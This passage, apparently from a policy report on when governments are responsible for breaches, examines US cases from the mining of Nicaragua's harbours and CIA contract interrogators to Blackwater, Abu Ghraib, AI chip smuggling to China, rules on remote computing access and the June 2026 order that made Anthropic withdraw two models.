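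A foreign government could easily confuse the two cases, because in both American diplomats can truthfully say that the constitution prevents the federal government from giving orders to the states. That explains why Bush failed in Texas, but it does not explain why federal agents leave a cannabis shop in Denver open. A treaty partner given this explanation should ask whether the central government can act directly on the people breaking the rule, and whether it has tried.

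### The five questions for Washington and the states

No one in Washington told police to withhold consular notice, and the training programme suggests that federal officials wanted them to give it. In the cannabis case, voters or legislatures told state agencies to license the trade. The federal instructions went only to federal prosecutors, whom Cole told to hold back. Washington did not direct or plan the sales, so they were not a breach it ordered.

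The federal government could not have known of every arrest of a foreigner, but Paraguay's lawsuit put it on notice of the problem in 1998, and by 2004 it had a list of 51 names. Federal officials could also read Colorado's cannabis proposals before voters approved them.

Texas gained very little from denying Medellín a hearing, beyond the finality of its verdicts and the right to refuse a president. States gain much more from cannabis through taxes on retail sales, which the INCB found ranged from 3 to 37 percent. The federal government also collected money, under a tax rule that bars businesses that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs from claiming ordinary deductions. Until April 2026, it taxed licensed medical sellers heavily as traffickers while declining to prosecute most of them, and it still treats recreational sellers this way.

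Nobody concealed either breach. Texas announced its execution dates, states publish their cannabis licensing rules, and the shops operate openly. By contrast, some Chinese local officials warned illegal factories before inspections and shielded counterfeiters. The openness of the American breaches makes the facts easy to establish but does not make the breaches less deliberate.

Exposure of consular-rights breaches brought better training, a commutation in Oklahoma and Bush's attempt to obey *Avena*, but it also led the United States to leave the protocol that had let other countries sue it. The withdrawal did not help the prisoners, and it spared Washington further judgments. The Board's criticism of legal cannabis had no effect that outsiders can measure. The number of American jurisdictions with legal non-medical cannabis rose from two in 2012 to 28 in 2025.

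## Contractors and armed proxies of the United States

Texas courts and Colorado licensing offices are part of the American state, but the United States has also worked through people outside it, including rebels, contract interrogators and private guards. Their outside status does little to show who made the decisions. A president approved the mining of Nicaragua's harbours by hired crews, and government lawyers approved interrogation methods that two contractors had drawn up. But no evidence has emerged that anyone in Washington ordered private guards to fire on civilians in Baghdad.

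### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, overthrew Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza. Former members of his National Guard and other opponents of the new government took up arms as the contras. From 1981 the CIA paid, trained and armed them. Press reports put their numbers at 500 in December 1981 and 12,000 about two years later. The Reagan administration said it was helping to defend El Salvador, and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels there.

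Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. Its lawyers included Abram Chayes, who co-wrote *On Compliance* in 1993. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the court treated the mining of the harbours very differently from the contras' own operations.

In early 1984 Latin Americans on the CIA's payroll laid mines from speedboats in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The agency called these crews, who were not contras, "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". American agents supervised and supplied them, reportedly from ships that stayed more than 12 miles offshore. Nobody warned merchant shipping, and according to Nicaragua the mines damaged Dutch, Soviet and Japanese vessels, among others. The CIA used similar crews to attack oil installations. One raid, on the port of Corinto, destroyed five storage tanks and forced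 many residents to leave.

The Court found that the president had authorised the mining and that the crews had acted on the CIA's instructions. It therefore held the United States responsible, although the crews were not American officials.

### The effective control test

Nicaragua also accused the contras of murder, torture, rape and kidnapping, and wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for these acts. The Court refused, without deciding whether the abuses had happened.

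The International Court of Justice considered two ways of attributing the contras' acts to the United States. The first was to treat the contras as an organ of the American government, which would have made the United States responsible for all their acts. That required almost complete dependence and control. The United States had largely financed, trained, armed and organised the main contra force, and a former contra leader, Edgar Chamorro, testified that the CIA had chosen or approved its commanders. But the contras went on fighting after Congress cut off military aid in October 1984, so they did not depend completely on the United States.

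The second approach was to look at particular operations. The Court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of those in which the abuses took place. Paying for the force, helping to choose its targets and planning its operations were not enough, even if that help was decisive.

Suppose a CIA officer picks a bridge as a target and supplies the explosives. The contras blow up the bridge, then kill prisoners in a nearby village. The killings count as an American act only if the CIA was also running the operation on the ground or had told the contras to kill prisoners.

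The United States was still responsible for what its own officials did. The Court held that arming and paying the contras was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua. It also condemned a manual that the CIA gave them in 1983, which advised them to "neutralize" judges and officials in front of an assembled crowd and to hire professional criminals for certain "jobs". The Court found that the United States had encouraged violations of the laws of war by distributing the manual, but that any murders that followed were the contras' own acts. A House committee blamed negligence and found that nobody except the author had paid much attention to the text. According to press reports, the author was a low-level contract employee.

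Critics usually object that the test gives governments a reason not to direct the fighters they sponsor too closely. A sponsor can supply money, weapons and general aims, leave the details to the fighters, and deny responsibility for any massacres. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser standard for organised armed groups. It required only "overall control" of the group, not instructions for each act. The International Court rejected that standard for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, reasoning that it would make states answer for too much conduct that was not their own.

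The objection is sound about the massacres, but a sponsor remains liable for the weapons and the manuals. The test is also a poor guide to a government's intentions, because it establishes who ran an operation, not whether the sponsor tolerated the abuses.

### The treaty and the American response

Most of the judgment rests on customary law. The United States had excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, so the judges could not apply the United Nations Charter directly. They did apply the Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation that the two countries had signed in 1956. Article XIX of that treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation between them.

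The Court found by fourteen votes to one that the mining had breached this article, with the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissenting. The trade embargo that Reagan declared on 1 May 1985 breached it too. Washington gave notice that day to end the treaty, but the treaty required a year's notice, so it still applied. An exception allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but the judges thought mining harbours could not possibly qualify.

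The United States had already left the case in January 1985, calling the Court's decision to hear the dispute "clearly and manifestly erroneous." That October it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and a year later it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. In *Medellín*, Chief Justice Roberts later described the veto as a way for the United States to avoid enforcement of the Court's judgments.

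The mining was an ordered breach under the five questions. The president approved it, CIA agents supervised it, and it served Washington's policy of pressuring the Sandinistas. Officials also hid their part in the campaign. Chamorro said the CIA told the contras to claim responsibility for several of the raids its own crews had carried out, and Reagan said on television in May 1984 that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. After the press and Congress exposed the operation, the Senate voted against spending money on mining. Nicaragua did not complain of further mining after the Court ordered a halt on 10 May.

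Apart from the advice in the manual, no order for the contras' abuses has come to light. But the officials behind the manual knew at least of allegations against the contras, and American military aid continued until the end of September 1984. CIA officials said they meant the manual to moderate the rebels' behaviour. Its advice on judges makes that hard to accept in full, and it is more accurate to say that the United States tolerated the abuses.

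### The psychologists and the CIA

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. The main public source on their treatment is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records but did not interview CIA officials, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. Fortune (2014) reported that intelligence officials and Republican senators disputed the study's conclusions and argued that the programme had produced valuable intelligence. The dispute has less bearing on the payments and approvals, because many of them appear in the agency's own files.

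In 2002 the CIA turned to two psychologists, whom the committee gave pseudonyms. Government Executive's *Psychologists' $81M Torture Contract Exposes CIA's 'Remarkably Broad' Acquisition Authorities* (2014) names them as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. They had worked at an Air Force school that prepares personnel for capture by exposing them to harsh treatment, but neither had ever interrogated anyone. They drew on the school's training to list methods for use on Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first important prisoner. The list included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning, and sleep deprivation, which the CIA imposed for up to 180 hours.

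The two psychologists interrogated prisoners and then assessed whether the same prisoners were fit for more interrogation. Dilanian reported that some CIA officers objected, and that one wrote in an email that the pair had a "vested interest" in waterboarding. The agency said such concerns led it to adopt a new rule for contractors in early 2003.

In 2005 the two men formed a company, and the CIA outsourced almost the whole programme to it. The contract could have been worth more than $180 million, and the company had received $81 million when the CIA ended it in 2009. By 2008 contractors made up 85 percent of the workforce in the unit that ran detention and interrogation. The CIA also promised to cover the company's legal costs, up to $5 million through 2021 according to HuffPost's *Architects Of CIA Torture Program Raked In $81 Million, Report Reveals*. According to Dawn, this was more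 generous than the protection the agency usually gives its own officers.

### Approval and the legal defence

The CIA asked the Justice Department to approve the methods in July 2002. On 1 August the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, approved ten of them for use on Abu Zubaydah.

It is less clear what President Bush knew. CIA records show no briefing for him on the specific methods until April 2006, after interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone them. Bush wrote in his memoir that he had discussed the methods with the CIA's director in 2002 and approved them. John Rizzo, the agency's former acting general counsel, disputes that account in his own memoir. At the White House's direction, the secretaries of state and defence received no details until September 2003. The White House feared that Colin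 Powell, the secretary of state, "would blow his stack", according to an internal CIA email.

The Convention against Torture, a binding treaty that the United States ratified in 1994, forbids officials to inflict severe pain or suffering for purposes such as obtaining information. It also covers private people who act with an official's consent, so hiring a contractor is no way around it. The government's lawyers made three main arguments:

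- The pain was not "severe". In 2002 they set the threshold at the level of pain that accompanies serious injury, such as organ failure.
- Even if a method did amount to torture, an interrogator might have a defence of necessity or self-defence under American criminal law.
- Article 16 of the treaty, which forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment short of torture, did not apply to prisons outside American jurisdiction. A Senate reservation also limited it to treatment that the American constitution forbids. The lawyers thought the methods passed that test, partly because they produced intelligence that saved lives.

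In 2004 the Justice Department itself withdrew the opinion containing the first argument. The second fails because the treaty accepts "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" as a justification for torture. The third has some basis in the wording of Article 16, but it is no defence to a charge of torture. The claim about saving lives came from the CIA, whose examples the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found inaccurate. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, wrote that in her personal view CIA prisoners "were tortured". No international court has ruled on the programme.

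Some of the worst treatment went beyond what the lawyers had approved, and CIA employees were responsible for much of it. At the prison the committee calls COBALT, using its own staff did not give the agency better control. The agency put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge, and untrained CIA officers used harsh methods that were never part of the formal programme. In November 2002 a prisoner they had left partly naked and chained to a concrete floor died, apparently of hypothermia.

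The approved programme was a breach that officials ordered, although the idea came from the contractors. Mitchell told an interviewer that he was "just a guy who got asked to do something for his country", according to Lincoln Daily News. This understates his part in designing the methods, but officials did make the decision. The CIA's leaders and lawyers knew of the methods before anyone used them. The psychologists made money, and the government hoped to gain intelligence.

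Much of the concealment was aimed at other Americans. The CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005. An internal review had counted at least 112 prisoners, but in January 2009 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, told an officer to keep the official number at 98, according to that officer's email.

Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006, after press reports and nervous host governments had made it hard to continue. In March 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the army's interrogation methods. Barack Obama imposed that limit by executive order in January 2009. A criminal investigation into the treatment of prisoners ended in 2012 without charges.

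### The shooting in Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater, which protected American diplomats under a State Department contract, opened fire in a crowded Baghdad square after a car bomb had gone off elsewhere in the city. Iraqi authorities counted 17 dead. The FBI counted 14, including children aged 9 and 11, and considered the deaths unjustified, according to Tamil Guardian's *UN criticises Trump after pardon of Blackwater contractors responsible for Iraqi massacre*. The guards said they had fired in self-defence.

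Only the United States could prosecute the contractors. In June 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government, the American-led occupation authority had reissued an order that made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi courts for acts under their contracts.

American law also had a gap. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let federal prosecutors charge civilians who committed crimes abroad while working for the military. Congress extended it in 2004 to contractors of other agencies, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. Blackwater's guards worked for diplomats, so their lawyers argued that no American court could try them. A federal appeals court rejected that argument only in 2017.

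The State Department also made the prosecution harder. Soon after the shooting, its investigators took statements from the guards and promised not to use them in a criminal case. A judge threw out the charges in December 2009 because prosecutors had relied on those statements, but an appeals court revived the case in 2011. A jury convicted four guards in 2014. After further appeals, Nicholas Slatten was convicted a second time and sentenced to life for first-degree murder, and the other three received shorter terms for voluntary and attempted manslaughter.

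President Trump pardoned all four Blackwater guards on 22 December 2020. The White House cited their military service and new doubts about an Iraqi investigator in the case. The United Nations working group on mercenaries said the pardons broke American obligations under the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians and prisoners in war (JURIST, *UN rights experts say Trump Blackwater pardons violated US obligations*, 2020).

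### Does a pardon change the breach?

A pardon thirteen years later cannot show that anyone ordered the shooting. It also does not retroactively make the shooting an American act, because forgiving a crime is different from adopting it as the state's own, which Khomeini did with the embassy occupation.

The Geneva Conventions separately require states to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and bring them to court. The working group considers that a state fails in this duty if it frees them afterwards. A defender of the pardons could reply that the United States did hold trials, that juries convicted the men of ordinary crimes under American law, and that they had spent about six years in prison. The treaties do not mention pardons, so the question is open. But if the pardons were a breach, the president ordered it himself, with a full trial record available to him.

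The pardons may also affect what later contractors expect, much as repeated purchases do for Chinese hackers. The working group warned that the pardons would "open doors to future abuses", according to Common Dreams (2020).

The State Department had reason to know that its Blackwater guards were dangerous, although nobody in Washington told them to shoot. A House committee's staff counted 195 shootings involving the company since 2005 and found that its guards had fired first in more than 80 percent. The department also benefited from aggressive guards. Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, told Congress that nobody under the company's protection had been killed.

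The guards claimed self-defence, which hid the nature of the shooting for a time, but federal agents and prosecutors worked for years to disprove the claim. Meanwhile, the State Department renewed the company's contract in 2008, and Iraq banned the company in 2009. The killings followed two years in which the department tolerated reckless shooting, and they are best read as an enforcement failure.

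### What the Montreux Document requires

On 17 September 2008, a year and a day after the shooting, 17 governments, including the United States, China and Iraq, agreed on a document setting out states' obligations when they use private military and security companies in war. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks, and the text appears in the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009). The document is not binding, but it restates duties that states already have under treaties and customary law and recommends ways to choose and supervise contractors. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, 59 states now participate.

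A state's duties depend on whether it hired the company, is the company's home country, or is the country where the guards work. In the Nisour Square case, the United States was both the employer and the home country, and the guards worked in Iraq.

A state that hires a company keeps all its obligations. It may not hand over tasks that the laws of war reserve for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. Within its power, it must take steps to prevent violations by the company's staff, punish those that occur, and make sure that the staff know the law. It must also have criminal laws that cover the gravest war crimes, and prosecute or extradite people suspected of torture. The gap in American jurisdiction over contractors was therefore a problem in itself, even though the courts later decided that it did not shield Blackwater's guards from prosecution.

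Whether a company's violations count as the state's own depends on the usual rules of attribution, which the document repeats, and not on the contract alone. Under those rules, the contract interrogators' use of approved methods on CIA prisoners was clearly an act of the United States. The case against the United States over Blackwater is weaker, because guarding a convoy may not count as a delegated public power and nobody instructed the guards to shoot. Both companies worked under federal contracts, so the two cases differ only in the evidence about instructions.

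### The Abu Ghraib lawsuit

States must also provide remedies for some contractor abuses, but those remedies can be hard to obtain, as a lawsuit over Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, shows. In 2003 American soldiers there abused and photographed Iraqi prisoners. The army had hired civilian interrogators from CACI, an American company. In 2008 former prisoners sued CACI, alleging that its interrogators had conspired with soldiers to mistreat them.

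At trial CACI argued that it was not liable for what its interrogators did because the army had been in charge of them. The first jury could not agree. In November 2024 a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026).

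An appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026. It held that a contractor can share the government's immunity only by proving that the government specifically authorised the contractor's actions (Chambers, 2026). A company using that defence therefore has to supply evidence that the abuse was an act of the state.

The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international law. That left at most claims for piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct, the three such violations that English law recognised when the statute was passed. On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals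 for the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March decision and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. This cancelled the jury's verdict, though the court did not re-examine the evidence. "We trusted a U.S. jury with our stories, and they believed us," said Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the plaintiffs, in a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represented him.

The five questions can be only partly answered for Abu Ghraib. No order from Washington for the abuse in the photographs has come to light. But a Senate inquiry concluded in 2008 that the abuse was not simply the work of a few soldiers acting on their own, and that senior officials' approval of harsh methods elsewhere had contributed. The army knew of the abuse by January 2004, when a soldier handed over the photographs. It opened an investigation, but the public did not see the photographs until April. CACI earned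 fees, and the army wanted intelligence. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers. No CACI employee faced criminal charges, and the company no longer owes the $42 million.

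## Smuggled AI chips and rented computing power

American limits on selling AI chips to China are domestic law. No treaty restricts the trade, and China never promised to help stop it, so smuggling doesn't put any government in breach of an agreement. But enforcement of the limits shows how well a government with a strong motive can police private companies in the AI industry. Although Washington was slow to restrain its guards in Baghdad and chose to leave cannabis shops open, it regards China's access to advanced chips as a threat to national security, and the FBI, federal prosecutors and the Commerce Department all work to prevent it.

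### What the controls forbid and who does the checking

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. A company needs a BIS licence to export a listed chip, or a server containing one, to China or Hong Kong, and so does anyone who re-exports them from a third country. The listed chips include Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, which developers use to train and run large AI models (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

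Private companies do most of the checking. A seller has to find out who will use the goods and where, and it breaks the rules if it ships them with "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. That makes it harder to plead ignorance than it was under "willfully" in the ring-magnet affair or "knowingly" in the 2015 hacking pledge.

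In January 2025 BIS added checks for the factories that make and package chips. If a designer that BIS has not approved orders an advanced processor, the factory must presume that the processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

The government's motive is strong but mixed, because it also wants American companies to sell abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and, as BIS explained, a new control on some advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but rescinded most of it only in November 2026. Meanwhile, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case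 review. Exporters spent about eighteen months unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of an American server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The announcement does not name the server maker, but Reuters linked all three men to Super Micro Computer.

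Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, and that the defendants and others then had them sent on to China under false paperwork. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that "massive quantities" went to China, including at least $510 million worth from late April to mid-May 2025, the only period for which it gives a figure. Press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, which the indictment does not allege.

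The manufacturer's compliance team inspected its customer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. They allege that Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

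A count of boxes and labels is therefore weak evidence of where chips are, and any treaty that tracked chips would face the same problem. An inspector who had switched on a random sample of the machines would probably have discovered the fraud. If the allegations against Liaw are true, the case also suggests that a company's compliance staff can be honest and still fail, because one of the people deceiving them sat on the board.

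### Megaspeed, California and the smaller cases

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of using companies he controlled to disguise orders for a firm called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, describes Megaspeed as based in Singapore and one alleged recipient as a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Scribner adds that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke the law. The new indictment charges three men but not Megaspeed.

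The California case concerns Greg Lui, who owns a computer supplier called EarthMade. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using paperwork that named a false buyer and destination. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping firms based in Malaysia paid EarthMade over $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies are usually paid to move goods, so a bank should have questioned such large payments from them to a supplier.

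Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a Chinese national, Zheng, and two Americans, Kelly and English, with conspiring from about May 2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China.

Few of these allegations have reached a verdict. Sun is the only defendant in the Super Micro case who has admitted guilt. His four counts include conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026), and his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

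| Defendant | Alleged scheme | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Super Micro servers | Pleaded guilty in October; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Liaw | Super Micro servers | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Super Micro servers | Fugitive |
| Shao | Super Micro servers, for Megaspeed and others | Charges unsealed in December; fugitive |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers, through Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested in October; charges unproven |

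EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five federal cases by the start of December. The records included guilty pleas and judgments, but also a decision to exclude key evidence in one case.

### How many chips got through

One transaction in the California indictment allows a rough conversion from dollars to chips. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each. Servers of this kind typically hold eight chips, so the price per chip was about $35,000, including a share of the rest of the server. At that price, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would hold about 14,500 chips. The full $2.5 billion would hold about 71,000, though prosecutors have not alleged that all of those servers went to China. Newer servers cost more, so the real numbers may be lower.

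These are only the cases that investigators found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The total is very uncertain because monitoring stations cannot detect smuggled chips as they detect CFC-11 in the air. Researchers have to rely on resale advertisements, trade records and interviews.

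BIS is small for this task. It has hundreds of employees, and Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover every kind of controlled export, from chips to machine tools. The servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice that budget. BIS also depends on other agencies for arrests and prosecutions, and on foreign governments for access to warehouses.

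Prosecutors were also slow. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but he was not indicted until September 2026. The Thai conspiracy allegedly began almost three years before the charges. Prosecution may deter future brokers, but a buyer who has had a chip for two years has already used it when it was most valuable.

### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese developer can use chips it does not own by renting servers in Malaysia. It sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets back a trained model, while the chips stay where the exporter said they would. Until late 2026, American controls dealt mainly with where the hardware went, so they left much of this business unrestricted.

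Renting seems to matter a great deal to some Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*) that Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company in Moonshot's position might exaggerate the damage to win help from Beijing or play it down to reassure investors.

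BIS (2026) released a rule in mid-November to stop companies from getting around the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It took effect on 19 November. BIS has to enforce the rule but, unusually, says in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a restricted chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm therefore cannot escape the rule by renting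 through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives

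1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 typical servers. To see what a developer could do with that many, let N be the number of chips, r the speed of each, u the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and t the time in seconds. The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, is

C = N × r × u × t

For training, an H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 40 percent is a reasonable value for u. In 90 days, 760 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order asked developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same chips more than ten years. The threshold is low enough to catch any attempt to train a leading model at one site. Smaller rentals are still useful for running finished models and modest experiments.

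Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Like the detention of oil tankers in port, this penalty falls directly on the operator, who needs a steady supply of new chips. It works even if the host country's government does nothing. It is weakest against an operator that already has all the chips it wants or can buy smuggled ones.

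The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This addresses a gap that the smuggling cases exposed. EconoTimes reports that the paperwork in one Los Angeles case looked valid when the goods left, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not then require licences. Prosecutors had to prove where the goods went next. Under the rule, BIS can question the buyer before anything ships.

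It is too early to say whether the rule works. Companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If BIS treats those rentals as violations, data centre owners will have a reason to go to court. If BIS accepts them as legal, it concedes that its controls had a gap for four years.

### What cloud companies could be asked to do

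A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power for AI, usually a cloud company. Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, in four roles. As securers, they would protect models and equipment from theft. As record keepers, they would let officials see who is using large amounts of computing power. As verifiers, they would check what customers do, and as enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers who break the rules.

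Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can check a customer's work without reading confidential data. They say providers already hold most of the non-confidential information needed to work out whether a job is a large training run or the everyday use of a finished model, and how much computing it has used. A provider can estimate the amount of computing with the equation above. It knows the speed of each chip and, from billing, how many the customer rented and for how long, so it only has to estimate u. A customer who splits one job among several providers is harder to follow, because each provider sees only its own share.

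The United States began to set up the record-keeping role and then stopped. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training the largest models. The department still had not adopted the proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the reporting requirement was based. The control on model weights, which would have given companies a legal reason to secure the weights, ended in November 2026 along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

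The remote-access rule brings back a narrower kind of verification. A data centre must now know where its customers' ultimate parents are based and how much computing power they receive, but not what they use it for. A Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese weapons laboratory therefore count the same way towards the threshold, although the rule has an exception for some commercial recommendation systems. An agreement that limited training runs would also need information about how customers use the computing power. The rule gives compute providers a form of the enforcer's role, since an operator without a licence must turn away large Chinese customers.

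*From Compute to Coercion* connects these roles with the duty of due diligence in international law. It argues that a state that owes this duty could meet it by making cloud providers identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in serious cases. It does not claim that the providers owe the duty themselves. The effort required would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, and how much control it has. This would make it easier to judge whether a state had been diligent, since a government that required no records from its cloud companies could hardly say afterwards that it had no means of knowing.

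### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare described these events in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order in June had asked developers for voluntary access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

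For months the department could not find out where thousands of servers had gone, yet it used the same body of law to remove two of the world's most capable AI models from the market. Anthropic has a known address, a large American staff and a public product that anyone with an account could check for compliance, while a broker who buys servers through a company in another country has none of these.

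Governments should be able to control a few named developers much better than many resellers, but several of the earlier cases suggest that they also need monitoring and the will to act on it. Beijing did not track its 16 known producers of carbon tetrachloride in real time until 2019, and it left Karl Lee alone for about a decade although he was easy to find.

The distinction between developers and resellers is also imprecise. Super Micro is a large, publicly traded American company with a compliance department, and the US government can observe it as easily as any developer. If prosecutors are right, the servers were diverted through the company because insiders broke its rules. A developer could have the same problem with an employee who copies a model's weights.

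More important, an order to withdraw a public product is unusually easy to enforce, because the government can see whether the developer has complied. An AI agreement might instead forbid developers to train models above a certain size. A company could break that rule inside its own data centre without releasing anything, and a letter from the Commerce Department would not reveal it. The June order shows that Washington can make a developer obey once it knows what to order, but it is much weaker evidence that Washington would discover a secret training run. To do that, it would need the kind of records that Heim and colleagues recommended.

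Not every developer can withdraw a model. Anthropic could because its customers reach the models through servers it controls. A developer that has published its weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

### What Beijing knows and what it can control

Servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars are hard to bring into a country without any official noticing, because somebody has to clear them through customs, install them and connect them to a large supply of electricity. Chinese officials can also read American indictments, which have described the trade in detail since at least March 2026. Beijing may not know of each shipment, but it almost certainly knows that Chinese companies buy restricted chips.

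China has little reason to stop chip smuggling. The export controls are meant to hold back its own AI industry, and a buyer who pays the duty on an American server has probably broken no Chinese law. China has also accepted no obligation on chips, so "tolerated breach" would be the wrong term, and its case for ignoring the smuggling is much better than its case for ignoring Karl Lee.

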